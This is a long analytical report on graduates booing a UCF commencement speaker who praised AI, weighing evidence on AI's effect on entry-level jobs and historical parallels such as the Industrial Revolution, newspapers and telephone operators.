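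There is no direct evidence that the clip added to the opposition to Schmidt. Malone does not mention UCF in the Associated Press report, although the report later describes Caulfield's speech. The second Daily Star article came out when the clip was at its most popular, but neither the reporter nor the organizers mention the clip. Audrey Zelinka, a master's student who helped lead the protest, had told the newspaper the week before that her group disagreed with Google's policies on AI and its work for the military. Her group had objected to Schmidt over AI before most people had heard of Caulfield. The roughly 400 signatures that the petition gained while the clip was circulating are weak evidence, since petitions tend to grow as an event approaches and this one was mainly about the lawsuit.

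The UCF video may still have influenced the booing at Arizona. The published interviews do not show anyone asking Arizona graduates whether they had seen it, and people who join in with a crowd may not know what made booing feel acceptable. But the graduates had been protesting Schmidt for two weeks, there had been a public call to boo him, and they had their own reasons to resent AI. Those factors are enough to explain the booing without the video.

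The clip's effect on journalists is much easier to document. Gizmodo introduced Schmidt as the season's second commencement speaker to be booed over AI, which left out the two booed in Tennessee and Wisconsin on May 9, six days before his speech. SiliconANGLE more carefully counted his as at least the third such incident in two weeks. Gizmodo probably overlooked the May 9 incidents because they had less publicity than Caulfield's booing, which millions of people had watched.

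## The graduates' objections and the evidence on entry-level jobs

Graduates who disliked Caulfield's speech told reporters that AI threatened the work they had trained for, that Caulfield and her examples had little to do with them, that the speech served corporate interests, and that AI harms the environment and people who live near data centers. Most of the available research concerns the complaint about jobs.

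News reports name about eight graduates who spoke to the press, out of a class of roughly 1,500, and all of them were critical. Their interviews show what the objections were, but are weak evidence of how many graduates shared each one.

### What the graduates said

Madison Fuentes, the creative writing graduate, asked ClickOrlando, "Why say that in a room full of creatives?" She said students were having a hard time "acknowledging that it's taking away job opportunities from us." She was disappointed by Caulfield's choice of words but said Caulfield might not have expected the reaction.

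Don Strouble, who was going into journalism, was more pessimistic. "Our career path is compromised by AI," he told Knight News, and he thought the same was true for graduates of the College of Arts and Humanities. According to Knight News's paraphrase, Jason Gansham called Caulfield tone deaf because her audience was about to look for entry-level jobs, which AI tends to eliminate. He may have put it less strongly.

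Fuentes was talking about opportunities that graduates are losing now, Strouble about a whole career, and Gansham about the first job. Research on young workers can provide some evidence on Fuentes's and Gansham's claims, but much less on Strouble's, because nobody has yet spent a career in journalism alongside generative AI.

Dillon Delaney's main complaint did not depend on Caulfield's remarks about AI. He told the Orlando Sentinel, in an article republished by the Miami Herald, that a real estate executive's background did not match the graduates' majors, interests and plans. He called the speech "word salad" and said it "really had nothing to do with me." This is a little unfair to Caulfield, who did talk about theater, music and art, and it is partly a complaint about UCF, which chose her. But her examples of success were mainly business leaders, politicians and athletes, so it is easy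 to see why Delaney, a digital media graduate, felt left out.

Houda Eletr objected that the speech served corporate interests and called Caulfield a "corporate mouthpiece." She told Greenberg that to praise Jeff Bezos and Howard Schultz to artists and communicators was "to spit on our efforts to flip the script," and she compared the speech to an advertisement that viewers cannot skip. She also praised the people who booed, saying they had refused "to take a check from the top 1%." No report shows that anyone paid Caulfield to promote AI, though her work at Lake Nona gives her some business reason to be enthusiastic about new technology in general.

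Orlando Weekly disclosed at the end of the article that Eletr is a former intern there and now a contributing writer. The connection doesn't discredit her account, since she was a graduate who sat through the speech and booed, but her statement is the most polished of those the graduates gave.

Strouble also objected to AI on environmental grounds, which do not depend on the job market. He accused businesspeople who favor AI of trying to "force a state of acceptance" of something hostile to the environment and to "the livelihood of people living near data centers," the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Knight News wrote that all the students it interviewed held a similar opinion about environmental damage, but the article quoted only Strouble on the subject. He gave no figures, and Caulfield does not seem to have discussed the environment.

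### The Cengage survey

The first statistic local coverage offered in support of the graduates came from a survey by Cengage, which sells educational technology. ClickOrlando reported that the survey covered 1,000 recent graduates and that only 30 percent of 2025 graduates had been able to find full-time jobs, compared with 41 percent in 2024.

The report left out that the 30 and 41 percent figures cover only graduates who had secured full-time jobs "related to their degree," as the Cengage Group (2025) announcement states. A creative writing graduate working full-time in a bank would not be counted in the 30 percent. Another 26 percent of the 2025 graduates were working in unrelated fields, up slightly from 24 percent the year before. In total, 56 percent of the 2025 graduates were working, compared with 65 percent of the previous class. That is still a clear decline, but it is much less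 alarming than seven in ten graduates being unable to find full-time work.

Cengage's *2025 Graduate Employability Report* (2025) surveyed 971 recent graduates, slightly fewer than ClickOrlando's round number, along with 865 hiring managers and 698 instructors. A fall of 11 points is probably too large to be chance in a sample of that size. Timing is a more serious problem, because Cengage published the results on September 9, 2025, when that May's graduates had been out of college for less than four months. The announcement does not make clear whether the 2024 graduates answered equally soon after finishing. If they had longer to look, more of them would have found suitable work even in an unchanged job market.

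Cengage also found that 33 percent of the 2025 graduates were unemployed and looking for work, compared with 20 percent of the 2024 graduates. In government survey data, unemployment among recent graduates was between 5 and 6 percent. Much of the difference is probably because Cengage's respondents were newer to the job market, since the government-based figure covers people up to age 27. Still, the difference is a good reason not to read Cengage's percentages as national rates.

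The survey is even weaker evidence about AI. Among employers, 76 percent were hiring the same number of entry-level workers or fewer, which includes companies that hadn't changed their hiring. Their reasons were a tight labor market (51 percent), AI (46 percent) and broader economic pressures (46 percent). They could evidently choose more than one reason, so those who chose AI may have considered it a minor factor.

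In Cengage's later survey of some of the same people, *How the Class of 2025 Is Navigating Entry-Level Work* (2026), 67 percent of those with jobs called their education very or extremely relevant to their current role. That suggests that some of the early trouble was temporary, but the question left out anyone who was still unemployed, as the UCF graduates feared they would be.

### Unemployment among recent graduates

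The New York Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, updates a series every quarter that is a better guide to the overall job market. It covers people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree and goes back to 1990. Quartz (2026) reported that 5.7 percent of them were unemployed in the first quarter of 2026, just before Caulfield spoke. The rate was 3.6 percent in March 2019.

In May, Fortune carried an Associated Press report that graduate unemployment was the highest in a dozen years. That comparison must exclude the pandemic, when the rate was briefly much higher. Even so, the UCF class was entering a poor job market by the standards of recent graduates. By June the unemployment rate for all workers was 4.1 percent, well below the graduates' 5.7 percent.

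Unemployment among recent graduates has fallen a little since. *College graduate unemployment eases, but many still work in jobs* (2026) puts the latest rate, for the third quarter of 2026, at 5.2 percent, the lowest in more than a year. But the share in jobs that typically don't require a degree, which the New York Fed calls underemployment, rose to 42.5 percent.

Underemployment is a poor measure for artists, although it sounds closer than unemployment to what worried the UCF graduates. The New York Fed counts graduates as underemployed if their occupation doesn't normally require a degree, so a film graduate with steady work as a camera operator might count as underemployed while doing the job she trained for. The New York Fed also cautions that underemployment need not mean low pay or unskilled work.

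These figures cannot show whether AI is responsible, and the longer history gives reason to doubt it. Recent graduates were once less likely to be unemployed than the average worker. Olson (2026), in *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker*, traces the reversal to early 2019, before the pandemic and almost four years before ChatGPT. The gap has since grown to its widest on record. Generative AI did not start the decline, though it could have made it worse. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn't Happened* sensibly points out that even if AI turns out not to be the cause, a degree no longer protects young workers as well as it did.

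### The payroll evidence for an AI effect

To find an effect of AI, researchers need to compare young people whose work AI can do with young people whose work it can't. The best-known attempt, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), uses payroll records from ADP, which handles wages for firms employing more than 26 million Americans. The November 2025 version, the latest available when Caulfield spoke, reported a 16 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI.

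The three Stanford economists have since extended their data to June 2026. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed in the sample throughout. It sorts occupations into five groups ranked by AI exposure, a measure of how much of the work current AI can do or assist with, and compares employment in each group with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

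Between 2022 and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the three least exposed groups. For every 100 young workers each set of occupations had in 2022, the exposed set now had about 89 and the other about 110. Since 89 is 19 percent less than 110, the authors describe employment of young workers in exposed jobs as 19 percent below where it would have been if it had kept pace. Almost half of that gap comes from growth in the comparison group, so the figure does not mean that 19 percent of the jobs disappeared.

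Successive versions of the paper put the gap at 13, 16 and 19 percent, but these figures overstate how fast it has grown because the method changed. The first two came from a statistical model that adjusts for events affecting a whole company, such as cutbacks across all staff in a bad year. The latest comes from a simpler comparison without that adjustment. By the simpler method, the gap widened from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026.

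Two other findings fit what the graduates feared. Workers over 25 in exposed occupations show no comparable gap, although they work in the same industries and face the same interest rates. The decline among young workers comes mainly from companies hiring fewer of them. Departures have also fallen, at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed, so people who already have these jobs are keeping them. The drop in hiring is a particular problem for someone who graduated in May and is still looking for a job.

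Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that this is because new graduates depend heavily on knowledge written down in textbooks and manuals, and AI is trained on the same kind of material. Experienced workers also have judgment gained on the job, which is harder for AI to reproduce. Records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, give this explanation some support. Young workers' employment has fallen most in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over to the model, and has not fallen in the same way where people mainly use it to help with their own work.

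The paper does not claim to prove that AI caused the gap, and one of its tests gives reason for caution. Exposed occupations employ more college graduates than others do, so if employers had lost interest in young graduates for some unrelated reason, those occupations would suffer more even if AI had no effect. Young workers' employment had grown about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for how many college graduates each occupation employs reduced the difference to about 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduced it to 8 points, an estimate too uncertain to rule out zero.

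AI is good at work that colleges prepare people for, so adjusting for education may remove some of AI's real effect along with the effects of other things. The adjustment therefore doesn't show that half of the effect was false. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, also acknowledge that the gap is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. The firms in those records are larger than average and have more workers in exposed occupations. The 19 percent figure is probably too high for the country as a whole, although US Census Bureau data show a similar pattern by age and industry.

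### How a weak job market can look like AI

When companies become cautious, many stop hiring before they lay anyone off. This affects new graduates much more than people who already have jobs, because all of those graduates need someone to hire them. Such a slowdown would produce high unemployment among recent graduates, modest unemployment overall and unanswered applications, even if no employer had ever used AI.

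A hiring freeze could also create a misleading link between AI exposure and falling employment among young workers. Many exposed jobs require a degree, so people tend to enter them at 22 or later, whereas people often start less exposed jobs in their teens. A freeze in 2023 would have kept 22-year-olds out of office jobs while leaving many people of the same age in the shop or warehouse jobs they already had. Young employment would then have fallen more in exposed occupations, even without any effect from AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues considered this possibility and found a similar gap among jobs that do not require a degree, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

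Employers have many reasons besides AI to be cautious about hiring. Drexel University's business school, Drexel LeBow (2026), found that the pullback in hiring new graduates was sharpest among small employers, where the expected decline was the largest in more than a decade. A small company short of money may not be able to afford a trainee. Levanon, Sigelman and colleagues (2025), in *No Country for Young Grads*, blame a preference for lean staffing since the pandemic and a growing surplus of graduates, as well as AI.

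Unemployment among young people without degrees also counts against AI as the main cause. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) reports that unemployment has risen over the past three years among young workers both with and without degrees. Those without degrees are considerably less likely to work in AI-exposed occupations, so if AI were driving the weakness, they should have escaped most of it. This is a strong argument against blaming AI for the whole problem, though AI could still be adding to the effects of a general slowdown for some graduates.

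Remote work is the most developed rival explanation. In NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming argues that junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT came out. New employees need training, which is harder to give at a distance, and a company that hires remotely can choose experienced people from across the country. A New York Fed analysis similarly found that remote work explains rising unemployment among young graduates better than AI does.

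Deming is right that nothing released in November 2022 can explain a decline that began that spring. But exposed occupations had done unusually well during the pandemic, when office workers could keep working from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that young workers in these occupations had only fallen back to about their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, and that they dropped below it afterward. The early decline could therefore be the end of a boom, and the later one could have a different cause. Allowing for remote work reduces the later gap in the ADP records between the most and least exposed occupations only from about 18 points to 15.

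A rejected applicant has almost no way to tell these causes apart, because applicants see mentions of AI in job advertisements but don't see the employer's hiring budget. Sami Wargo, a digital media graduate from Marquette, told the Associated Press that she had applied for around 30 jobs without success, and that many of the employers advertised for people who could "collaborate with AI." She did not know what that meant, since most of her classes had banned her from using it. NPR reports that 47 percent of recent graduates in a ZipRecruiter survey said AI had already affected hiring in their field. The survey is useful evidence of what graduates believe, but not of why employers turned them down.

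Employers have an incentive to blame job cuts on AI, because it sounds better to investors than weak sales. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has called AI a convenient scapegoat for downsizing. He invests in AI companies and would prefer that the public not blame them, but he may be right about some of the cuts.

### The class of 2026 in its first summer

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) is the most direct test of what happened to people who graduated alongside the UCF class. Fairlie and Wu used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, to study people aged 22 to 25 who had left school and whose highest qualification was a bachelor's degree. They concentrated on June, July and August 2026, partly because they thought 2026 might be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect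 to show.

Unemployment among recent graduates is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than during the rest of the year because so many start looking for work at once. Comparing May with July would therefore show a rise in unemployment for any graduating class. Fairlie and Wu instead compared summer 2026 with the previous four summers, and compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees. They found no significant rise in unemployment in any of these comparisons.

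Official unemployment figures count only people who have looked for work recently, which excludes discouraged graduates who have stopped applying. Fairlie and Wu also tried a broader definition that included everyone outside the workforce who said they wanted a job. This raised the graduates' rate by nearly two percentage points, but again there was no significant increase in 2026.

The two studies measure different things, though their results seem to conflict. Suppose a graduate wants to write advertising copy, finds no openings and takes a job at a hotel. The payroll study would show one fewer young worker in an exposed occupation and one more in a less exposed one. Fairlie and Wu's study would count her as employed, just as if she had found a copywriting job. Both results could be accurate if AI is changing which jobs graduates get more than whether they get one.

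If AI had been reducing opportunities gradually since 2023, the comparison summers of 2023, 2024 and 2025 would already reflect some of the decline, and 2026 would look fairly ordinary beside them. Household surveys also include far fewer young graduates than payroll records do, so a moderate effect might not show up clearly. Fairlie and Wu's result is therefore good evidence against a sudden collapse in the summer after Caulfield's speech, but weaker evidence against a slow decline.

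The University of Chicago economist Anders Humlum told NPR that if AI were replacing beginners, the companies that spend the most on it should be hiring fewer of them. He cited a study of more than 21,000 US firms by the finance company Ramp and the research company Revelio Labs. At the firms investing most in AI, the number of entry-level employees grew by 12 percent in the two years after they adopted it.

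That is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI simply eliminates junior jobs. But companies that can afford a lot of new software are often growing anyway, and growing companies hire. The 12 percent would mean more if we knew how fast the same companies would have grown without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't is a promising way to isolate its effects, but they warn that it is hard in such studies to separate those effects from the reasons a firm adopted AI.

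### Writing, design, journalism and media

The clearest damage is in computing, and most of this research is not about the jobs the UCF graduates wanted. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) describes data suggesting that graduates in computer science and related fields face a job market as tough as in a major recession. The Economist compared fields of study using surveys of new graduates from 2022 to 2024 and also found markedly worse results in the fields most exposed to AI, including computer science. In the least exposed fields, which included philosophy, the share in full-time work fell by only 1.5 percentage points.

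That comparison is little comfort to the Friday evening audience, which had few philosophy graduates but many game designers. Game designers often need programming skills or work closely with programmers, so the computing figures are at least partly relevant to them.

The evidence on writers, illustrators and journalists is only indirect. The payroll gap persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues remove computer occupations and technology companies, so it extends beyond software. NPR mentions marketing managers among the exposed workers. It also interviewed Jacqueline Kline, who had finished a master's degree in communications at Florida State University that spring and had applied for more than 500 entry-level jobs since December. Kline thought AI might be part of the reason she was still looking, but she knew no more about the employers' decisions than Wargo did.

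The main studies could also miss harm to creative work because of how they count jobs. The ADP sample includes only full-time employees, and few of its firms have fewer than ten workers, while many illustrators, writers and film crew freelance or work for very small companies. If a magazine used AI to make a picture it would once have paid a freelancer for, the payroll data would show no lost job. The household survey would be little better, since an illustrator who loses half her commissions is still employed. The national results therefore shouldn't reassure the graduates much, though this gap doesn't show that they were right, because the studies would also miss any growth in freelance work.

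With those limits, the evidence best supports Fuentes. Payroll records show fewer openings for young workers in exposed occupations, and AI is a plausible partial cause, though she was more certain of it than the economists are. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, writes that "a tough labor market for young workers may be partly due to AI," which seems about right. Gansham's claim, at least as Knight News paraphrased it, goes too far. About 89 young workers remained in exposed jobs for every 100 in 2022, and hiring continues, though more slowly. Strouble may be right about journalism, but none of these studies gives a separate result for young journalists.

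The graduates were also worried about the decades ahead, which payroll records don't cover. Brynjolfsson, Deming and Humlum disagree about how AI is affecting entry-level jobs in 2026, but they share some of this longer-term concern. In July, all three signed an open letter warning that AI could cause widespread job displacement.

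## The case for the speech and its comparison with past technology

Caulfield had fewer defenders than critics. Her defenders argued that her description of AI was accurate, that the graduates would do better to adapt than to protest, and that booing a guest is rude. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the other two. Caulfield herself made a different argument, based on history, and economists have studied parts of it closely.

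### Whether she was right about AI

A UCF graduate writing for OutKick, a sports and culture site, defended the accuracy of her remark in the Fox News article. The writer thought she was "not wrong" to call AI the next industrial revolution, though nobody should expect applause for it from people who "might lose some gigs to AI." (The article also says the crowd booed her offstage. In fact she finished the speech.)

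This defense is stronger than it may look. Graduates who told reporters that AI threatened their careers must have believed that it would change a great deal of work, which is most of what people mean by an industrial revolution. If a speaker thinks something important is about to happen to her audience, she doesn't help them by leaving it out because they won't like it.

The Industrial Revolution made Britain rich but ruined many skilled workers, so a graduate could agree with Caulfield's comparison and boo it for that reason. She had also just called change "very exciting," which signaled that she thought the audience should be excited too. The OutKick writer defends the comparison as accurate but says little about her excitement.

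### Adapting or protesting

Ronn Torossian, a public relations executive and the founder of 5W AI Communications, makes the most forceful case for adapting to AI in *University of Central Florida Has Many Unemployable Graduates*. He writes that AI is changing the economics of journalism, advertising, film and public relations, and that UCF should have taught it as the "production environment" in which its students will spend their careers. He blames the university more than the students and says the university owes Caulfield a thank-you note.

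Torossian also admired Caulfield's composure, saying that she "paused, smiled, called the boos 'passion,' and finished her speech." That is fair, because although the transcript in Mediaite shows her flustered, she never scolded the audience. He was less polite about the graduates, whom he called "children."

The practical part of Torossian's advice is sound. Some employers ask for people who can work with AI, and a graduate who refuses to use it will probably rule herself out of those jobs. But he offers no evidence about what UCF taught, and the April dispute over its "Art of AI" class suggests that the university was teaching the subject in some form. He is also careless with facts. He says UCF held two ceremonies that weekend, when it held six, and that Jensen Huang's speech at Carnegie Mellon came two weeks before Caulfield's, when it came after hers. His company sells AI communications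 services, so he has a commercial reason to want people to adapt to AI.

The larger difficulty is that the graduates could boo AI and still learn to use an image generator. Individual effort also can't create openings. If a studio that used to hire ten junior artists now hires four, six of its ten applicants will be turned away even if all ten have learned the new software. The number of people the studio hires depends partly on how it decides to use AI, and people who want to influence such decisions have to object to somebody. The journalism graduate Don Strouble made roughly this point when he complained about being pushed to accept AI.

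### Whether it was rude

FOX 35 Orlando broadcast a debate on whether the students were justified or disrespectful. The participants were the station's Marlisa Goldsmith, Russ Rollins of the radio show Monsters in the Morning, and producer Kendall Beebe.

There is a good case that the booing was disrespectful. Caulfield was a guest who had insulted nobody, and she could not argue with a whole arena from the lectern. Relatives who had come to see someone graduate might have liked to hear the speech without interruption. The OutKick writer, who felt sorry for her, pointed out that she had not brought divisive politics into the ceremony, and that audiences normally sit through a dull commencement address and clap at the end.

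However, the graduates were a captive audience with almost no way to reply except booing. Speakers also owe their audiences some consideration, and a master's student told Knight News that the speech left many graduates "feeling upset and not inspired."

Booing someone mid-sentence is rude, but this was a fairly mild case. The crowd interrupted Caulfield for seconds at a time and let her finish, so nobody lost the chance to hear her. Strangers online were much harsher, but the graduates were not responsible for that. The rudeness of the boos has no bearing on whether she was right.

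### Caulfield's historical argument

Caulfield's comparison of AI with the internet and the cellphone comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Earlier technologies caused fears like those people now have about AI.
2. Those technologies created more than they destroyed.
3. AI resembles them in the ways that matter.
4. Optimism about AI is therefore reasonable.

Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* lists the printing press, the steam engine, electricity, cash machines and the internet among the earlier inventions that people expected to cause mass unemployment, and none of them did.

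The fear that new technology will leave nobody with work has been wrong so far, but the fear that a particular trade will decline has often been right. An economist quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2026) says that the buying power of weavers' wages more than halved in the first two decades of the nineteenth century. The UCF graduates who spoke to reporters were mostly worried about their own fields, so it is only partly reassuring that mass unemployment never came.

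Strong evidence supports the claim that technology creates more work than it destroys. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) uses the US Census Bureau's index of the job titles people write on census forms. The index has about 30,000 occupation entries, and comparing its editions shows when new kinds of work appeared. "Technician, fingernail" entered the index in 2000 and "solar photovoltaic electrician" in 2018. The economists estimate that most Americans now work in specialties introduced since 1940.

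In *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, Chandar agrees that job creation has historically outweighed job losses. He is also one of the three Stanford economists who found the employment gap among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, so one can accept Caulfield's history and still think that AI is hurting some graduates now.

But not every invention creates work. Autor and colleagues also compared the text of US patents with descriptions of occupations to distinguish automation, which takes over workers' tasks, from augmentation, which makes what workers produce better, more varied or more useful, as solar cells did for electricians. They found that augmentation led to new kinds of jobs and raised employment in the occupations it affected, while automation reduced employment and did not lead to new kinds of jobs. Over the past four decades, the losses from automation seem to have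 grown while the gains from augmentation have not, though they warn that their measures are too rough to be conclusive.

An animator would want to know whether AI will help her make better films or replace her. It could help some animators and replace others. Caulfield's examples could not show which would happen to her, because they were all about what technology had done for the economy as a whole.

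### The Industrial Revolution and Engels' pause

The phrase that drew the boos suggests a comparison with Britain between about 1760 and 1840. Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*, reported that British output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages, or what workers' pay could buy, rose by only 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123 percent compared with 90 percent. Allen named the earlier period of slow wage growth after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in a book published in 1845, around the time that period was ending.

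Setting both measures at 100 in 1780 makes the delay easier to see:

| Year | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1780 | 100 | 100 |
| 1840 | 146 | 112 |
| 1900 | 277 | 250 |

By 1900, wages bought two and a half times as much as in 1780. An optimist in 1780 would have been right about the country and, eventually, about its workers. But Allen finds that real wages did not grow at all between 1800 and 1830, long enough for a worker who started at 20 to turn 50. Output per worker grew by 0.63 percent a year over the same period, or about 21 percent in total.

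In Allen's account, most of the gain went to the owners of capital. New machinery roughly doubled the rate of profit, and capital's share of national income rose from about 20 percent in the late eighteenth century to over 40 percent by the mid-nineteenth. Owners invested much of this income in more machinery. Once there was enough capital to make full use of the new technology, wages began to rise with output. Allen treats the delay in wage growth as part of the growth process and doubts that bad harvests or wars are needed to explain it.

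Other economic historians dispute both the figures and the explanation. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, calculates that Allen's method should have given 39 percent growth in output per worker, not 46. He also points out that real wages rose by 18 percent, not 12, on a cost-of-living index Allen himself constructed. Together, these changes reduce the gap between output and wage growth from 34 percentage points to 21.

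Crafts also argues that workers' share of national income hardly changed. The prices of goods Britain made, such as cotton cloth, were falling faster than the cost of living, so wages could keep up with the value of what workers produced even while their standard of living lagged behind their output. By his figures, living standards rose slowly mainly because productivity did. In the 50 years to 1820, output per worker rose by about 16 percent and real wages by about 12 percent. Crafts considers even that small rise in wages a good result, because the population was growing so fast that in earlier centuries wages would probably have fallen.

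Some estimates show no pause. Crafts cites Gregory Clark's estimate that real wages rose by 46.5 percent between 1780 and 1840, and Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf's estimate of 35 percent. If Clark is right, wages grew faster than output. Allen had rejected Clark's earlier figures as unconvincing, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either alternative.

The Economist's *Mass unemployment induced by AI would be unprecedented* uses this more recent work to question whether the pause is a useful guide to AI. It adds that the number of Britons in work grew from 4.5 million in 1760 to 12 million in 1860. That counts against the idea that machines left people idle, although much of the increase came from population growth.

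Allen and Crafts disagree mainly about why workers gained little in the half century before 1820. Allen argues that owners took the gains, while Crafts argues that the gains were small. The difference matters for AI. If Allen is right, a technology can raise output quickly for decades before most workers benefit. If Crafts is right, productivity grew too slowly during the Industrial Revolution to show what happens when it rises fast, and Caulfield's comparison is less informative than she or her critics supposed.

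Both also discuss averages, but the weavers did much worse than average. Wladawsky-Berger quotes the economist David Autor as saying that many artisans whose skills lost their value never recovered.

### The internet and newspapers

Caulfield's own example, the internet, is more recent and much better documented. It created many jobs, including at Apple, Google and Meta, the companies she named. It also damaged some trades, including one that the Nicholson School trains people for.

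In 1990, US newspaper publishers employed 490,600 people, according to official statistics in FRED's *Employment for Information* (2026). In 2000, when millions of Americans were already online, they still employed 459,000. That number fell to 266,600 by 2010 and 82,200 by 2025. A journalism graduate who joined a newspaper in 2000 would have seen little in the employment figures to suggest that 82 percent of the industry's jobs would disappear over the next 25 years.

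These figures include advertising and printing staff as well as journalists. Reportearth's *The lost newspaper jobs of 2025* explains that they also leave out growth at non-newspaper online publications. A Pew Research Center analysis partly fills that gap by counting reporters, editors, photographers and videographers across the news industry. Between 2008 and 2020, newspapers went from about 71,000 such jobs to 31,000, while digital news organizations went from 7,400 to about 18,000. The internet created new journalism jobs, but only about one for every four that newspapers lost. Total newsroom employment, including television and radio, fell from about 114,000 to 85,000.

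Some of the job losses were due to the severe recession that began at the end of 2007, during which newspapers cut staff heavily. But readers and advertisers had been moving online before then, and they did not come back when the economy recovered. Two of Caulfield's three success stories, Google and Meta, earn most of their money from advertising, which used to pay for newspapers. They grew partly by taking that revenue from the trade some of her listeners were about to enter.

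This shows how her claim about the economy as a whole can be true even while a particular group of graduates does badly, since an unemployed reporter could not simply take one of the new jobs in software engineering.

### Whether AI is like earlier technologies

Caulfield's argument is weakest in its comparison of AI with the technologies she mentioned. In the past, machines took over some tasks and people moved to others that machines could not do. Farm workers went to factories, and later generations went to offices. This pattern can continue only if there is still work that people do better. AI can already write, draw and program, and its developers are trying to extend it to nearly everything else people do at a desk.

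Carnegie Endowment (2026) quotes the economist Anton Korinek as saying that if developers succeed in building artificial general intelligence, "we are not looking at another Industrial Revolution." He means that human labor might become optional for the economy, whereas in Britain it eventually became more valuable. On this view, Caulfield's phrase understated how much AI could change the economy.

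Other researchers think AI will spread slowly, as electricity did, because organizations take years to change how they work. The Carnegie Endowment reduces the disagreement to two questions: when AI will be able to do many kinds of work reliably, and how quickly and strongly new jobs will appear. It places Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, among the alarmed, which makes them less reassuring about work than Caulfield was.

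Current employment figures cannot settle the matter. Jacobin's *The Bosses’ Oldest Dream* (2026) takes the Stanford payroll research as a sign that AI is already harming young workers, while Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, reports that the company's head of economics sees no significant effect on the US labor market. The newspaper figures for 2000 show that a severe decline can follow a calm early period, but we would also see a calm period if little were going to change.

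### Brad Smith's reply to the graduates

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a more careful version of Caulfield's comparison a month after her speech, in his essay *AI, jobs, and the next generation*, published on June 9, 2026. The essay discusses the season's booing at length and calls it "a powerful wake-up call for the tech sector," but does not name Caulfield.

Smith took the graduates more seriously than Torossian did. He noted that US counties with large college towns have the country's highest rates of AI use, and wrote that companies should pay attention when people who use a technology complain about it. He also described how Princeton seniors rejected a popular design for their class jacket because its designer had used AI, and wore jackets labeled "100 percent human" instead.

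He also conceded that graduates were right to be concerned about jobs, because AI was automating tasks in entry-level positions and tech companies were under pressure to cut staff to help pay for the technology. He wrote that trade tensions, geopolitical uncertainty and a correction after companies hired too many people early in the decade were also to blame.

His historical example was photography, which suits an audience of artists much better than the cellphone does. The French painter Paul Delaroche supposedly declared, "From today, painting is dead!" when he saw an early photograph. Portrait painting declined at first, but by the 1870s the Impressionists were painting light and atmosphere in ways a camera could not, and later movements went further.

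This is a convincing argument that art survives new technology, but it is much less reassuring about artists' incomes. Smith dates the invention of the camera to 1838, more than 30 years before the Impressionists, so a portrait painter who lost his customers in the 1840s would have been old or dead by the time painting found its new direction. The Impressionists also succeeded by doing what the camera couldn't, and an illustrator today can't count on finding a style that an image generator can't copy.

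Smith advised graduates to keep pursuing the subjects they cared about and to become fluent in AI. He recommended an exercise from two colleagues at LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. Workers list the tasks in their jobs and sort them into those AI can do, those they can do with AI, and those only people can do. Workers who put nearly everything in the first group should think about a different kind of job. The exercise is sensible for people who have jobs, but a new graduate doesn't have one yet, and the simple tasks in the first group are often the ones beginners are hired to do.

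The Next Web's *Microsoft's president responds to the AI backlash with a 3,000-word essay* (2026) criticized Smith for making no commitment to slow the deployment of AI, protect entry-level roles or pay for large-scale retraining. The criticism is accurate. Microsoft promised to play an "active part" in addressing the problem, and Smith called for a broad public conversation that would include unions and students, but he didn't say that the company would hire any additional graduates. Microsoft cannot protect beginners across the whole economy, but it can decide how many to hire itself, and Smith had just told them that their concerns were justified.

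### What history offers a new graduate

Telephone operators are probably the closest historical comparison to the graduates. In the 1920s, operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for young American women, who connected each call by plugging in wires by hand. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced operators city by city with mechanical switches, in exchanges serving more than half of the US network.

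Feigenbaum and Gross (2020), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared cities before and after local telephone exchanges were automated. The number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent, and they estimate that this may have closed off an entry-level job for as many as 10 to 15 percent of young women. Yet young women who reached working age afterward were just as likely to have jobs as before. They became secretaries, typists and restaurant workers, at similar or slightly lower wages. But women who were already operators were less likely to be working ten years later, and those who were working had more often moved to lower-paid occupations.

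Caulfield's optimism has real support, because people who have not yet settled into an occupation can change direction more easily than those who have. More recently, the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* found that workers under 30 and those with more education are the most likely to hold new kinds of jobs, which pay better than existing work does for similar people.

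But operating a switchboard was one job in one industry, and other employers wanted young women who could type. Feigenbaum and Gross find that the recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and where the Great Depression had reduced demand for workers. AI affects many occupations at once, including secretarial work. The payroll evidence also suggests that this time newcomers to the workforce are bearing the burden.

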